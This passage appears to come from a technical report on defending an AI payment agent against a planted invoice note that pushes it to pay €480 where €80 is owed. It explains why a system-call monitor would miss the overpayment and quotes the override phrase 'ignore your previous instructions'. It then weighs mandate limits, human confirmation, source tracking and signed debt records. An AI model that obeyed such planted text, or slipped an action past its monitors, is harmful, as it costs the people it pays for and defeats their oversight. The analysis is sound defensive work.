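AEGIS would probably not catch the €480 payment, even if it reported instantly. This is an inference from its design, since Li and colleagues did not test payments. Its system-call monitor would record almost the same activity for payments of €80 and €480. In both cases the agent opens an invoice it is allowed to read, connects to a payment service it is allowed to use, and sends a short message. The messages differ by one digit, and the monitor counts the bytes sent without interpreting a payment's contents.

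The text search might recognise a note that begins "ignore your previous instructions", but it would be less likely to recognise "balance including arrears: €480", which is ordinary language for an invoice.

A developer could add a payment rule to the profile, but "pay no more than €500" would only repeat the mandate. To catch the error, a rule would have to state that the debt was €80 or refer to a record of it, and watching the agent more closely does not supply that information.

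### Remedies and their costs

Four remedies address different causes of the overpayment. The evidence for them mostly covers how they work, and much less of it covers how often they succeed. In their survey of research from 2024 to 2026, Zhou and Zhang compare systems by what each controls and assumes. They also recommend that tests measure which unauthorised effects remain possible, as well as what an agent does. If an agent ignored the note and paid €80, a test might count that as a success even though nothing would have prevented the agent from paying €480.

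#### Narrower mandates

Lowering the limit reduces the possible loss without requiring the payment service to interpret invoices. If the debt is €80, the note could cause an overpayment of up to €420 with a €500 limit, but only up to €20 with a €100 limit.

The drawback is that the company has to predict its bills, because a genuine invoice for €150 would now make the agent stop and ask for more authority. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent's plan is often incomplete when it receives its authority, because it may discover a resource or choose a tool only after seeing intermediate results. A grant therefore has to leave some room for discovery.

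One system in their survey, MiniScope, selects permissions that cover the agent's proposed plan. Another, Progent, requires approval before a policy expands. These systems can remove authority an agent does not need, but if the agent reads the invoice before it proposes its plan, the plan may already include a €480 payment.

#### Confirmation of the exact transaction

An employee could sign an approval of both the payee and the sum before the payment goes through. SUDP, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, ties the user's approval to a standard description of one operation. A custodian keeps the credentials away from the agent and executes only the operation that matches the approval.

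Asking the employee to confirm the payment adds judgement that a fixed rule lacks. The employee may remember that the supplier normally charges €80, or know that the last delivery was damaged. But €480 to a familiar supplier can look unremarkable on a confirmation screen, so the employee needs to see the order from the company's records beside it. A summary written by the agent is a poor substitute because it may repeat the note's claim about arrears.

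Confirmation also takes time. If a company pays 200 invoices a month and an employee spends one minute checking each, the work takes more than three hours. Otsuka and colleagues examine a scheme that sends approval requests to a user's own device and conclude that it cannot keep up with autonomous agents. Janus, an intermediate approach, applies standing rules first and passes the remaining calls to an assistant that can consult the user. This saves time, but no person would see a €480 payment that satisfies the rules.

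#### Tracking the source of each value

ToolFence, as described in Zhou and Zhang's survey, checks where the sensitive values in a request came from, much as AgentCap does. For the invoice, a rule could allow only the "total due" field to set the amount. A separate program would read €80 from that field and pass it directly to the payment tool. The note could still mislead the model about arrears, but it could not change the amount.

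This protection works only if the system can reliably separate the fields and the trusted field is correct. If the planted text changes the total to €480, or a clerk mistypes it, the system will accurately trace the wrong number to an approved source.

It is also hard to choose how strict the tracker should be, because anything the model writes after reading the note may depend on it. A tracker that marks all later output as untrusted will block legitimate payments, while one that follows only copied values may miss a note that leads the agent to pay early or to pay the same invoice twice. The stricter tracker offers more protection, but it requires developers to keep sensitive decisions away from the model that reads untrusted text, which removes some of the flexibility that makes an agent useful.

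#### Independent checks of the debt

The most direct check is to get the amount the company owes from a source other than the invoice. The company's purchasing system could sign a statement that €80 is due on this order, and the payment service, or a gate in front of it, could refuse any larger sum. This applies the signed-precondition model to a debt. Salfeld-Nebgen argues that such checks can address well-formed actions whose correctness depends on an outside fact, and that behavioural monitoring and sandboxing cannot judge these actions because the data they observe does not include that fact.

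Businesses already do something similar when they compare an invoice with the purchase order and delivery record before paying. The check works whether the agent asked for €480 because of a planted note, a false total or a typing error.

The source must be independent. If the purchasing system imports the amount due from the same invoice, its signed statement may repeat the false figure. The company also has to keep its orders accurate and connect its systems, which may cost more than the occasional €400 error. If an emergency repair has no order or agreed price, there may be nothing to check the bill against, and an employee would have to confirm it.

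The remedies behave differently if the facts of the case change:

| Remedy | The note asks for €480, but the total is €80 | The invoice's total is falsely €480 | The company owes €80 but disputes the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate limited to €100 | Stops the overpayment | Stops the overpayment | Allows €80 |
| Employee confirmation | Works if the employee checks the total | Works if the employee checks the order | Works if the employee knows of the dispute |
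| Source tracking | Works if only the total can set the sum | Allows €480 | Allows €80 |
| Signed statement of the debt | Stops the overpayment | Stops the overpayment | Works only if the statement covers disputes |

In the disputed case, nobody has attacked the agent and the amount is correct. A manager may have decided that morning to withhold payment until the supplier replaces damaged goods. The purchasing system can include the dispute in its signed statement if the manager has recorded it, but if the manager has told nobody, the agent can learn of it only by asking the manager.
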